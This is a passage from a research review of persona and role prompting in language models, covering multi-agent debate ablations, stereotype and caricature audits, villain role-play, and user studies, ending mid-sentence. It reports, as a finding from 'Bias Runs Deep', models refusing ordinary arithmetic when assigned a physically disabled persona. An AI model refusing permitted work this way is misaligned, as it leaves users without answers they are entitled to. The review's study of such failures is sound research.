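| Scientific | 3.18 | 3.52 | 3.95 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

The LLM judge ranked the discussion first on all four tests. Human raters clearly preferred it on two, but on the AUT they put it only 0.04 points ahead of debate, compared with the LLM judge's 0.71, and on the scientific test they rated debate slightly higher. By the human ratings, then, nearly all of the gain on the AUT could be achieved without roles.

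The discussion also scored well for elaboration, but its answers were longer. On the AUT, they averaged 28 words, against 15 for a single agent, and people's elaboration scores correlated with length at 0.83. When the question was how a donkey and a horse are alike, one answer was that both might accompany humans on interstellar missions. Ten people gave it an average of 3.88 for elaboration, while the LLM judge gave it 1. The answers were not scored for utility.

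### Removing the roles or the discussion

The ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time, gave these originality scores from the LLM judge:

| Test | One agent, no role | Discussion without roles | Roles without phase instructions | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 3.47 | 3.95 | 4.58 | 4.44 |
| Instances | 2.46 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 3.65 |
| Similarities | 2.66 | 3.04 | 2.98 | 3.29 |
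| Scientific | 3.18 | 3.72 | 3.58 | 3.95 |

Removing the roles lowered originality on every test, by 0.34 points on average. However, the group without roles still beat the single agent by 0.56 points, about 60 percent of the full method's gain. Part of that 0.56-point gain may come from the instruction in the discussion prompts to answer as diversely and creatively as possible.

The reverse test, which Lu and colleagues label "Role w/o discussion", is less clean because it removes only the instructions for the three phases, and agents with roles still worked as a group. This version did better than the full method on the AUT but worse on the other tests, by 0.31 to 0.37 points.

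A better way to remove the discussion is to give one agent a role and let it work alone. Lu and colleagues also did this, apparently on the AUT. The ten roles averaged 3.61, only 0.14 above the score with no role, and ranged from 3.43 for the social entrepreneur to 3.86 for the futurist. They also tried the Six Thinking Hats, where each hat stands for a way of thinking. The green hat, for innovation, scored 3.71, and the black hat, for caution, scored 3.66.

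Roles therefore seem to add much more to a group of agents than to a single agent. One possible reason is that the agents use up the obvious ideas over five rounds, and different roles keep them from all moving on to the same new ones. To test this, the researchers would have needed a single agent that wrote five lists in a row. Moon and colleagues' five-round prompt did roughly that with a newer model, and it raised originality considerably without any persona.

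Zhao and colleagues also tried discussion without roles. Two or three copies of GPT-3.5 took turns for up to three rounds, each using the previous answer as inspiration. More agents and more rounds generally raised scores, with the largest gains in originality. With only one round, however, adding agents lowered all four scores. They suggest this happened because later agents kept rejecting earlier answers and no agent got a second turn to review the result. Since the agents were identical, the procedure is much like having one model revise its own answer several times, but Zhao and colleagues did not test self-revision.

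### One model playing every part

In *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) had one model write every part of a discussion in a single reply, instead of using several agents. They call this method Solo Performance Prompting. The model first lists the participants the task needs, always including an "AI Assistant" as leader. The participants offer what they know, the leader writes a draft, the others criticise it, and the leader revises it until everyone is satisfied.

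The main task was to write a story containing the answers to five or ten trivia questions. One question asked for the last song on the second album by the singer Jay Chou, so GPT-4 invented a Jay Chou fan, who supplied the title. A program checked each story for the correct answers, so the score measures factual recall, not originality. The other tasks were a word game, Codenames, and logic puzzles. These are GPT-4's scores, in percent:

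| Prompt | Story, 5 questions | Story, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Step by step | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| One round of self-revision | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Several personas | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

This result is probably consistent with the finding that expert roles do not improve recall, though it looks like an exception. When the story needed the answer to only one question, all the prompts did about equally well. If the Jay Chou fan had given the model better access to facts about Jay Chou, the persona should have helped there too. More likely, the brainstorming step makes the model answer each question before it starts the story. A plain instruction to answer the questions first might do the same, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. They also say it is unclear how far a persona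 improves knowledge of a field.

Participants chosen for the task did better than a fixed pair, "AI Assistant" and "Expert", and adding detailed profiles of the participants did not improve the results. The method did not help GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Llama 2 often listed the participants and then stopped without writing their lines.

### Reasoning methods in place of characters

In *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that copies of one model all reason in the same way even when given different characters. Their method, DMAD, assigns each agent a different procedure. For maths, one agent works step by step, another first states the general principle behind the problem, and a third writes a Python program. Each agent then reads the others' working and answers and tries again, and the most common answer becomes the final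 one.

With GPT-4o mini on competition maths, DMAD averaged 70.4 percent over three runs and a debate in which every agent reasoned step by step averaged 69.9 percent, a difference within the noise. A debate with assigned roles scored 62.4 percent, lower than the 67.3 percent for one model reasoning step by step. The roles were an affirmative side, a negative side, a moderator and a judge, so the result shows the harm from telling a model to argue a side more than the effect of giving it a character.

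Liu and colleagues also counted the problems on which debate with one procedure never reached the right answer but debate with another did. Step-by-step debate failed on 70 such problems. DMAD solved 48 of them, and a debate in which every agent wrote programs solved 49. A mixture of procedures is still useful when nobody knows in advance which one suits a problem. The two-way reasoning prompt that made lists of nouns more varied than personas did in Moon and colleagues' experiment is based on the same idea.

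### The cost of extra attempts

Four agents writing for five rounds produce 20 lists, while the single agent in Lu and colleagues' comparison wrote one. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from the roles or the discussion. For questions with a known answer, majority voting over the same number of attempts is a simple control.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng ran this control with 23 small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026). In each debate, three agents answered over three rounds, and the control was a vote among nine separate answers. The agents in the persona debates had the three personas whose representations in the model differed most from one another. The biographies have no single answer to vote on, so their figures show how many of the checkable claims were correct.

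| Task | One answer | Nine answers | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CSQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

Debate beat a single answer on most tasks but never clearly beat nine independent answers, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents read one another's work. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent in the second round and then stayed level.

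Personas lowered the scores on every task. Teams of three nearly identical personas did worst, losing 7.3 points on CSQA compared with debate without personas. Ferreira and colleagues had expected the most dissimilar teams to do worst, since one persona was a Zen master who communicates in koans. They conclude that playing any persona uses up capacity that a small model needs for the task. That conclusion is slightly too broad, because every team came from a set of 50 deliberately extreme personas, and the most similar trios were narrow evaluators who judged everything by a single measure. Ordinary professions might lower scores less. The loss was also smaller in more capable models.

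More varied personas did not make the agents' first answers disagree more often, which weakens the usual reason for using varied personas in a debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a more direct way to get variety, which is to pick a more diverse set of candidate answers before the debate starts. Combined with a second change, this method beat both ordinary debate and voting on six benchmarks.

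Other audits mostly agree that extra computation explains much of the benefit of debate. *PACE* (2026) summarises several of them. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matched or beat debate when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. Kim and colleagues (a different Kim, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested 260 configurations of agents with tools and found that the gains from adding agents shrank as the underlying model improved. Once a single agent scored above about 45 percent, extra agents made results worse.

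One exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), in which two GPT-4o agents debated for five rounds to infer product attributes that a listing does not state, and beat a vote among ten separate answers. The comparison matched the number of calls to the model, but not the amount of text each call processed.

None of these audits covers creative work, where a vote would select the most common idea. A fair control for the umbrella discussion would be 20 lists written separately, some with roles and some without, followed by the same final selection. Lu and colleagues did not include such a control.

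### Drifting into agreement

Agents with different roles can also lose their differences as they talk, as the copied lists in the umbrella discussion suggest. *When Debate Fails* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues) attributes part of this to the shared model. Because all the agents have the same habits of reasoning, a debate can reinforce a bias instead of correcting it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) found that agents told to seek consensus echoed one another without challenge, while agents made to compete misled the judge with overconfident claims.

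Announcing the roles may add to the problem. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) cites evidence from Choi and colleagues that revealing agents' identities biases which arguments win. In *LLM Discussion*, every agent had to state its role in each round, so the other agents might have given extra weight to a futurist's idea on a question about innovation.

The closest test for open-ended work is *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), in which agents with roles such as "The Skeptic" discussed a topic and an editor then turned the conversation into a research proposal. Each setting produced 1,000 proposals, from 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. The paper reports a loss of diversity, which it links to the way interaction between agents makes their ideas less independent.

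An earlier experiment on research ideas had more encouraging results. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) used one agent to propose and revise ideas and others to criticise them. Diversity was highest, at 0.81, when the proposer had the specialised persona. The best overall results came from three critics and two or three rounds of revision, but each extra critic and round also gave the proposer more text to work from.

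## Audits of stereotyped and shallow characters

A persona can move a model away from its usual answers and still produce a cliché. For example, a model playing an 80-year-old may talk about learning to use technology whatever the question. A hundred such answers would all differ clearly from the default yet be nearly interchangeable. Most research on this problem comes from people who want models to stand in for survey respondents rather than produce better ideas, but their methods work on any text a model writes in character.

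### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as text that both individuates and exaggerates. Text individuates when a reader could tell the persona's answers from anyone else's. This isn't a fault in itself, since people's opinions differ with their backgrounds. Text exaggerates when it focuses on the persona's characteristic features instead of responding to the topic.

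The method compares three sets of 100 texts. In one example, GPT-4 writes comments for an online forum:

| Set | Who comments | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A nonbinary person | How to read guitar music |
| Default persona | A person | How to read guitar music |
| Default topic | A nonbinary person | None given |

To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues convert the comments to embeddings and train a classifier on 80 percent of them to distinguish the simulation's comments from the default persona's. The individuation score is the classifier's accuracy on the other 20 percent. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, so there is no caricature to look for.

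Measuring exaggeration takes more steps. A statistical test first finds the words that distinguish the two default sets from each other. When the topic was how to dress for a funeral, the words for a nonbinary person included "gender" and "identity", and the words for the topic included "funeral" and "dark". Each word gets an embedding, averaged over the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average topic word from the average persona word gives an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. If *c* is the average cosine similarity between a set of comments and this axis, the exaggeration score is

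$$\frac{c_{\text{simulation}} - c_{\text{default persona}}}{c_{\text{default topic}} - c_{\text{default persona}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the comments read like anyone's comments on the topic, and 1 means that they read like what the persona writes when given no topic. For example, if the similarities were 0.4 for the simulation, −0.2 for the default topic and 0.6 for the default persona, the score would be (0.4 + 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

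In one of the guitar comments, GPT-4 wrote as a nonbinary person and called learning to read music "a really empowering journey" that transcends the limits of gender. When it wrote as a man, it praised an online guide for its clear steps. Only the first comment is mainly about its author's identity, though neither explains how to read guitar music.

Cheng and colleagues tested 14 personas, along with the neutral "person", on forum topics and on questions from opinion surveys. A classifier distinguished every persona from the default at better than chance. On the forum, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the survey interviews, the top five were the same except that an 80-year-old persona replaced the Black one. General, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced the most caricature.

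These results are for a 2023 model, and the method can miss stereotypes in any model. When given no topic, GPT-4 had women write reviews of vacuum cleaners, which is a plain stereotype. The persona end of the axis therefore consisted of words such as "suction", which rarely come up in a comment about holidays, so the woman persona got a low exaggeration score. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can pass their test and still contain stereotypes.

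### Outsiders' views of a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models' texts with people's, whereas CoMPosT compares a model's texts only with one another. They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, took on each identity and answered the same open questions, 100 times per question.

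Wang and colleagues expected the models to sound like outsiders imitating a group, because people seldom state their own identity when they write online. Text that mentions "a blind person", for example, is often by someone who can see. They asked what it is like to have a given identity in America today and made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures of similarity on each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. In the role of a person with impaired vision, one model began an answer about immigration with regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic, a task in which the persona changed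 the answers little.

All four models also flattened the groups, meaning that a hundred answers written as one identity varied less than a hundred answers from people with that identity. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points on a rating scale. Their answers about being nonbinary repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant described using both "he" and "they". Anyone who runs the same demographic persona many times should therefore expect repetition, even if the first answer seems fresh.

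Assigning a role does not always make a model's answers stereotyped, and how the question is put may also matter. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared asking a model to answer as a persona with asking it to predict how members of a group would answer. When GPT-4o mini made predictions, a classifier could identify the group from them more than 90 percent of the time in several domains, far more often than it could from people's own answers. When the model answered as a persona, the classifier was close to chance in most domains, though it reached 83.6 percent for personality.

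### Later models

Newer models have not steadily improved. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and repeated the request until they had 10,000 profiles from each. Every profile gave a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. If the characters were free of stereotypes, a character's ethnicity, for instance, should reveal nothing about the character's job. Cao and colleagues measured how far each pair of attributes departed from this using Cramér's V,

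$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(k-1,\,r-1)}}$$

where χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the attributes were unrelated, *n* is the number of profiles, and *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories. They then rescaled V so that results above 1 count as very high.

Averaged over 16 pairs of attributes, the score fell from 0.803 for GPT-3.5 to 0.678 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.838 for GPT-4.1 and 0.950 for GPT-5. Part of the rise could come from stock characters. A model that always made Maria Gonzalez a teacher would score high on the link between names and jobs, even if the pairing was not a stereotype. But without the four pairs that involve names, the average still rises from 0.62 for GPT-4o to 0.85 for GPT-5. Most of that rise comes from ethnicity and sexual orientation, while the average for gender barely changed.

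The largest audit of stories is *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which covered 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as being poor or nonbinary, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. With 79 attributes, 36 situations and 10 languages, each model wrote 28,440 stories of about 200 words. Three other models read every story and filled in a profile of the character. Le Jeune and colleagues then calculated the lift of each association,

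$$\text{Lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 10 percent of all characters worked in the arts but 40 percent of nonbinary characters did, the lift would be 4, meaning that arts jobs were four times as common among nonbinary characters as among all characters. The audit kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

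Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 over-represented nonbinary characters in the arts, and 12 over-represented Jewish characters in finance. Models that ranked higher in general ability did no better. Each model also rated how harmful the associations were. Compared with people, the models overrated the harm of gender stereotypes and underrated the harm of those about age, religion and immigration, which may explain why Cao and colleagues found gender the steadiest of their categories.

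Many of these stories would look harmless on their own, since plenty of nonbinary people do work in the arts. Like diversity, this kind of stereotyping is visible only across a set of outputs, so a writer who asks for one story cannot see it. The ratings of harm are less reliable than the counts, because British raters also judged associations that appeared only in Hindi or Arabic stories.

### Playing villains

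Fiction needs characters who are unlike a helpful assistant. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can play them. They used 800 characters from existing books, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene.

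LLM judges listed every lapse from the profile and gave it a severity from 1 to 5. The character's score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where *D* is the total severity, $D_m$ is the worst single lapse and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. For example, a character who speaks four times and has one lapse of severity 4 scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of the suspicious king Erawan. GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score at 2.96, wrote a battle of wits full of "calculated smiles and subtle provocations". Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode, which scored 2.53 on villains, also wrote a hostile scene, but one without any scheming, in which Maeve calls Erawan an arrogant fool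 and he shoves her.

Yi and colleagues attribute the lower scores for less moral characters to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Their evidence for the decline is good, but their evidence for its cause is weaker. They did not compare models before and after safety training. Most of the decline (0.43 of 0.59 points) occurs between flawed characters and egoists, and only 0.09 points occur between egoists and villains, where a conflict with safety training should be strongest. Models did lose more points on average for negative traits than for positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). However, among the ten most common traits, they lost the most at every moral level for loyalty, which developers do not train models to avoid. Letting the models reason first did not improve their scores.

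The score also measures consistency rather than depth. A villain described only as cruel could sneer in every line without losing a point. Claude's Maeve lost points because her profile also described her as sophisticated and deceitful. CoMPosT would tend to penalise the sneering villain for repeating his defining trait, even though the same repetition can earn a high consistency score.

There is little direct evidence on character depth, and it concerns the user profiles, or personas, that product designers work with more than fiction. *Persona-L has Entered the Chat* (2024) cites a study in which design professionals rated model-written personas low on credibility, empathy and memorability, partly because the personas' answers were generic and changed between prompts. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) cites another study in which people saw no significant difference in quality between model-written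 and human-written personas.

### Personas that make a model reason worse

Stereotypes can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with character. Luz de Araujo and Roth cite a model's refusal to do arithmetic as a physically disabled person, which Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bias Runs Deep*. They gave four models 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law and medicine. They averaged each result over three wordings of the role prompt and three runs.

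With GPT-3.5, a physically disabled persona scored on average 33 percent lower, in relative terms, than an able-bodied one. A religious persona scored 69 percent lower on college chemistry than a persona described only as "a human". Refusals made up 58 percent of the disabled persona's errors. But even when both personas attempted the question, a Trump supporter persona scored 39 percent lower on college maths than an Obama supporter persona. Users can spot a refusal, but not a wrong answer to a question the model would have got right in another role.

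The prompts may have made the effect larger. One told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages guesses about what the person would not know. But being religious does not imply ignorance of chemistry, so the guess was a stereotype.

GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the study, showed bias for 42 percent of personas, compared with 80 percent for the main version of GPT-3.5. These counts are hard to interpret because a persona counted as biased if it did significantly worse on even one of the 24 sets. If each test had a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, an unaffected persona would still be counted with probability

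$$1 - 0.975^{24} \approx 0.46$$

The tests may have been stricter than that, but the figure for GPT-4 Turbo alone is weak evidence of widespread bias. The large losses with GPT-3.5 are much harder to explain by chance.

Later results suggest that the largest effects have faded in some models. In Uzor and colleagues' test of Igbo culture, for instance, no social role significantly changed the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash. But demographic personas can still change how a model handles disagreement. *From Single to Societal* (2025) measured how often agents kept their first answers in a problem-solving task. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 59.2 percent of the time without a persona and between 41.7 and 51.9 percent with a race or gender persona. GPT-4o kept its first answers slightly less often with a race persona and slightly more often with a gender persona, while DeepSeek-V3 kept them slightly more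 often with either. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) also cites findings that assigned identities can lead to motivated reasoning when models respond to evidence, so the effect goes beyond style.

### One cliché for another

A recognisable type is useful to someone who wants ideas that differ from the model's default. In CoMPosT, the personas that avoided caricature best were also the ones that changed the output least. GPT-4's forum comments as a man or a woman had the lowest exaggeration scores, but they were also the hardest to tell from comments by "a person". The nonbinary persona changed the comments much more, but towards a single theme. A strong type easily moves the model away from its default because the training text contains so much about it. For the same reason, a hundred people who use the same type will get much the same answers.

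A stereotyped character matters more when it appears in the finished work. Suppose a model playing a ship's cook suggests storing spices in a tin can. The idea is just as useful even if anyone would expect it from a cook, and a company can consider it alongside ideas from a nurse and a mountaineer. Ordinary personas also increased variety across sessions by mixing many people. In a short story or a simulated survey, the character is the product, so readers see the stereotype directly.

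Mixing models has limits when they share a stereotype. Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied product ideas by pooling them from several companies' models. A publisher who pooled stories this way would still get too many nonbinary artists, because all 23 models in *StereoTales* associated being nonbinary with being an artist. Asking for a character who defies the stereotype does not always work either. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* cites a study in which models sometimes replaced the requested attitude with the one stereotypical of the persona's group.

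### Remedies in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to stereotype, but the results are mixed. Gupta and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to make no stereotypical assumptions, not to refuse, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. None of these instructions helped much, and the last widened the gap between atheist and religious personas. Changing the disabled persona to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions worked much better, but only because the researchers knew the subject in advance. With the newer models in *StereoTales*, forbidding stereotypical portrayals reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. Le Jeune and colleagues did not rate the quality of the stories, so it is unknown whether the instructions made the writing worse.

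For the topic with the most caricature, Cheng and colleagues also found that exaggeration fell as the prompts became more specific. The prompts had five levels of detail, from the single word "health" to a question about the best thing someone ever did for their mental health during a dark period. Exaggeration probably fell because the more specific prompts gave the model more to write about than the persona.

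*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested the wording of the persona. Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender, and answered survey questions for eight of those combinations. Some prompts conveyed the identity with a label such as "a Hispanic woman", others with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". The prompt could address the model directly, tell it to think of such a person, or use an interview in which the persona states its race and gender in answer to questions.

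One audit measured stereotyping by counting words that appeared significantly more often for a given group than for White or male personas. For Black personas, these included "resilience" and "strength". Indicating the group through a name and using an interview format produced the fewest such words in all five models. Prompt format sometimes also had a large effect on the language of the output. When an English prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, the model wrote 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions in another language. With the same label in the interview format, it wrote all of them in English.

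Names may work partly because models miss the identity they are meant to signal. For example, the models took Jeanbaptiste, a surname associated with Black Americans, to belong to a history enthusiast from Paris. In the survey test, where real groups differ, names brought the best model, OLMo-2-7B, no closer to people's answers than labels did. Labels in the interview format reduced its average distance from those answers from 0.14 to 0.12 (random answers scored 0.25). Wang and colleagues had more success with names, which often made answers written as Black men and Black women more like those of real group members, though less so for White personas.

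Another option is to leave out demographic labels. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with star signs, personality types, political leanings and short everyday descriptions, such as a person who has a cat called George and likes chicken and rice. On three tasks where the only goal was a wide range of answers, every model could reach its widest range without labels for race, gender, age or disability. The everyday descriptions did best in three of the four models. Some of that advantage is superficial, because the models often worked persona details such as the cat into their answers, which can make answers look different when the underlying idea is the same.

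### Adding a life history

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that the common suggestion of replacing the type with a person who has a job, habits and a past can make the problem worse. They generated about a million personas with six open models, at four levels of detail. The plainest had only an age, sex, race and state drawn from census data. At the next two levels, a model filled in a form, first with facts such as education, then also with details such as politics and leisure. At the last level, it wrote a free-form description. The personas then voted in simulated US elections and answered survey questions.

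The more of a persona the model had written, the further the results were from reality. With Llama 3.1 70B, the census personas came closest to the 2024 result, while the personas with full descriptions voted Democratic in every state. The latter also preferred expensive green cars to cheap ordinary ones and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The wording of the descriptions partly explains these results, since words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were frequent and words for hardship were missing. The added details made the personas more alike because they all came from the same model, which evidently tends to describe cheerful people.

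*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that more detailed and realistic profiles bring simulated personalities closer to human norms. It attributes many reported problems, including bias, to a lack of detail. *MetaPersona* (2026) likewise credits an earlier method, Anthology, with showing that first-person life stories work better than lists of demographic facts. The source of the details explains only part of the disagreement. The scaling study got its closest match from data about real people, but models also wrote some of the profiles that did well. The two conflicting studies also measured different things, and a set of personas could have a realistic spread of personalities while agreeing far too much about politics.

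Details from real interviews avoid the model's bias toward cheerful people. Lutz and colleagues distinguish their interview format, which only rearranges a few demographic facts, from work by Park and colleagues that adds what real people said in interviews. Li and colleagues accept that data collected from people can give the most faithful simulations, but it is expensive and raises privacy problems. Adding such details has another drawback for creative work, since irrelevant biographical details lowered accuracy in *Principled Personas*. None of these studies tested whether making a persona more lifelike leads to better ideas.

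Readers' impressions are a poor way to check whether a remedy has worked. Cheng and colleagues point out that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), 93 percent of annotators judged model-enriched personas more realistic than real people's written descriptions of themselves.

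## Experiments with people who use role-prompted assistants

Users can ignore an assistant's suggestions, rewrite them or combine them with other ideas, so a role that changes a model's output may have little effect on their work. The role may also change what users think of the assistant, or of their own contribution, without changing the work itself. Only experiments with human participants can test these effects, and few of them vary only the role.

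### A divergent coach and a convergent one

In *Scaffolding Creativity*, Rosenbaum, David and colleagues (2025) gave 105 students at a design and engineering college 20 minutes to work out how libraries could attract more young adults. The chat window had two send buttons, labelled Taylor and Alex. For 73 of the students, Taylor's prompt encouraged divergent thinking, and Alex's encouraged convergent thinking, which means evaluating ideas and narrowing them down. For the other 32, both buttons led to the same ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers did not tell any of the students how Taylor and Alex differed.

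The students still noticed a difference. On a five-point scale, those with the real personas rated Taylor 3.65 for increasing their creativity, while the control group rated Taylor 2.76, a gap of 0.69 standard deviations. Alex's ratings were nearly the same in both groups (2.70 and 2.76). Asked which of the two had helped more, 79 percent of the persona group leaned towards Taylor. In the control group, 59 percent leaned towards Alex, although both buttons did the same thing for them.

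Rosenbaum and colleagues report that the control group significantly preferred Alex and the persona group had no significant preference. But they compared the averages with 2.0 instead of 2.5, the midpoint of the 1-to-4 scale. Compared with 2.5, the persona group's preference for Taylor is very clear (*t* ≈ −5.6), and the control group's preference for Alex could easily be chance (*t* ≈ 1.1).

The effect on the students' ideas was less clear. The persona group averaged 8.55 ideas and the control group 9.23, which is not a significant difference, and each student's own ideas were equally varied in both groups. However, ideas differed more from student to student in the persona group. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each student's ideas into a single point, and the average distance to others in the same group was 0.34 with the personas and 0.28 without. They call this distance originality,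 but it is closer to diversity across users. Part of the gap may exist because the control group had slightly more ideas, and averaging more ideas pulls a student's point towards the overall average. The paper reports no ratings of how well the ideas would work.

Students' impressions of the personas didn't predict these scores well. Most credited Taylor, but those who preferred Alex tended, if anything, to score higher on originality (correlation about 0.22, *p* ≈ 0.08). Every student in the persona group could use both, so the experiment can't show which persona made the difference.

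The experiment also can't show that a persona was responsible. Taylor ran at a temperature of 0.8 and Alex at 0.3. Both coached the students, while ChatGPT just answered them, and the persona group had two assistants that really differed. The students knew Taylor only as a name on a button, so an unnamed prompt to explore many options might have worked just as well.

An earlier experiment, which used no persona, suggests that coaching alone would not have raised the scores. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, had 460 people do the AUT with seven ideas from GPT-4o, with seven strategies for finding ideas, or with no help. While the help was available, originality was about the same in all three groups, but people with the strategies had fewer ideas than people with no help. In a later round without help, the strategy group's ideas were less original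 and less varied than those of the group that had never had help. A fixed list of strategies offers much less than a conversation, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from Taylor and Alex's coaching.

### Two specialists or one generalist

The same research group later tested assistants with specialised roles. For *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), they recruited 419 people online to write an argumentative essay and a creative one, with five minutes for each. Only 247 passed the checks and produced two usable essays, and the researchers suspect many of the rest were bots.

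Participants wrote alone, with one general-purpose assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), or with both models at once, each in its own role. For the creative essay, one model commented on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other examined logic and evidence. The roles were randomly assigned to the models. GPT-5.2 scored the essays from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with human scores on a sample of 83 essays.

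| Support | Quality gain over no AI | Similarity of ideas across writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.735 |
| One generalist | 0.332 | 0.748 |
| Two specialists | 0.234 | 0.737 |

The single assistant and the specialised pair both improved the essays, and the difference in quality between them was not significant. Ideas were significantly more alike with the single assistant than with no assistant (*p* = 0.033), but about as alike with the pair as with no assistant. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pair preserved more diversity than the single assistant, but the direct comparison between the two was not significant (*p* = 0.065).

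Even if the difference is real, the roles may not have caused it, since writers with the pair also had two models and two sources of advice. Separating these effects would require a pair without roles, or one assistant that covered both roles. Every pair also had the same two roles, but a persona acts as a sampling cue only when different sessions get different personas. Writers with two assistants may also have taken less from either one. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) tested models alone and found that roles made little difference to overall creativity. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents with different personas scored 0.267, compared with 0.269 for teams without personas, though the teams with personas produced more useful and less novel ideas.

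The arrangement did affect how people felt. Those who had worked with one assistant were the least confident afterwards that they could write well on their own, while those with two were closer in confidence to the people who had written alone. But people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, and found the support less helpful. One participant preferred Claude because ChatGPT "just kept suggesting counterarguments". The researchers had told ChatGPT to do that, so the participant mistook an assigned role for a trait of the model.

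In the paper's other experiment, 315 people practised maths problems either alone or with GPT-5.2 playing a tutor, two fellow pupils, or all three. One pupil made arithmetic mistakes and the other misunderstood concepts. When people then solved similar problems without help, they got about 42 percent right if they had practised alone, 48 percent with the pupils, 59 percent with the tutor and 65 percent with all three. Neither gain from adding the pupils was significant on its own. Still, a flawed character that would lower a model's own benchmark score might help people learn by letting them spot its mistakes.

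### When people edit or write the final text

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the persona. The tasks were to suggest a scientific hypothesis, for example about why the stars are disappearing one by one, and to write a story of three to five sentences from three given words. The researchers collected about 50 answers per task in each of 11 settings, which varied who supplied the ideas, the draft and the final version.

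People took part in nine of the settings, 450 of them for the hypotheses and 1,800 for the stories. In the other two, the model wrote everything, to represent users who copy its answer unchanged. Those users are simulated, and so are the adoption rates in the main analysis. If a share *x* of people use the assistant, the diversity of everyone's answers is

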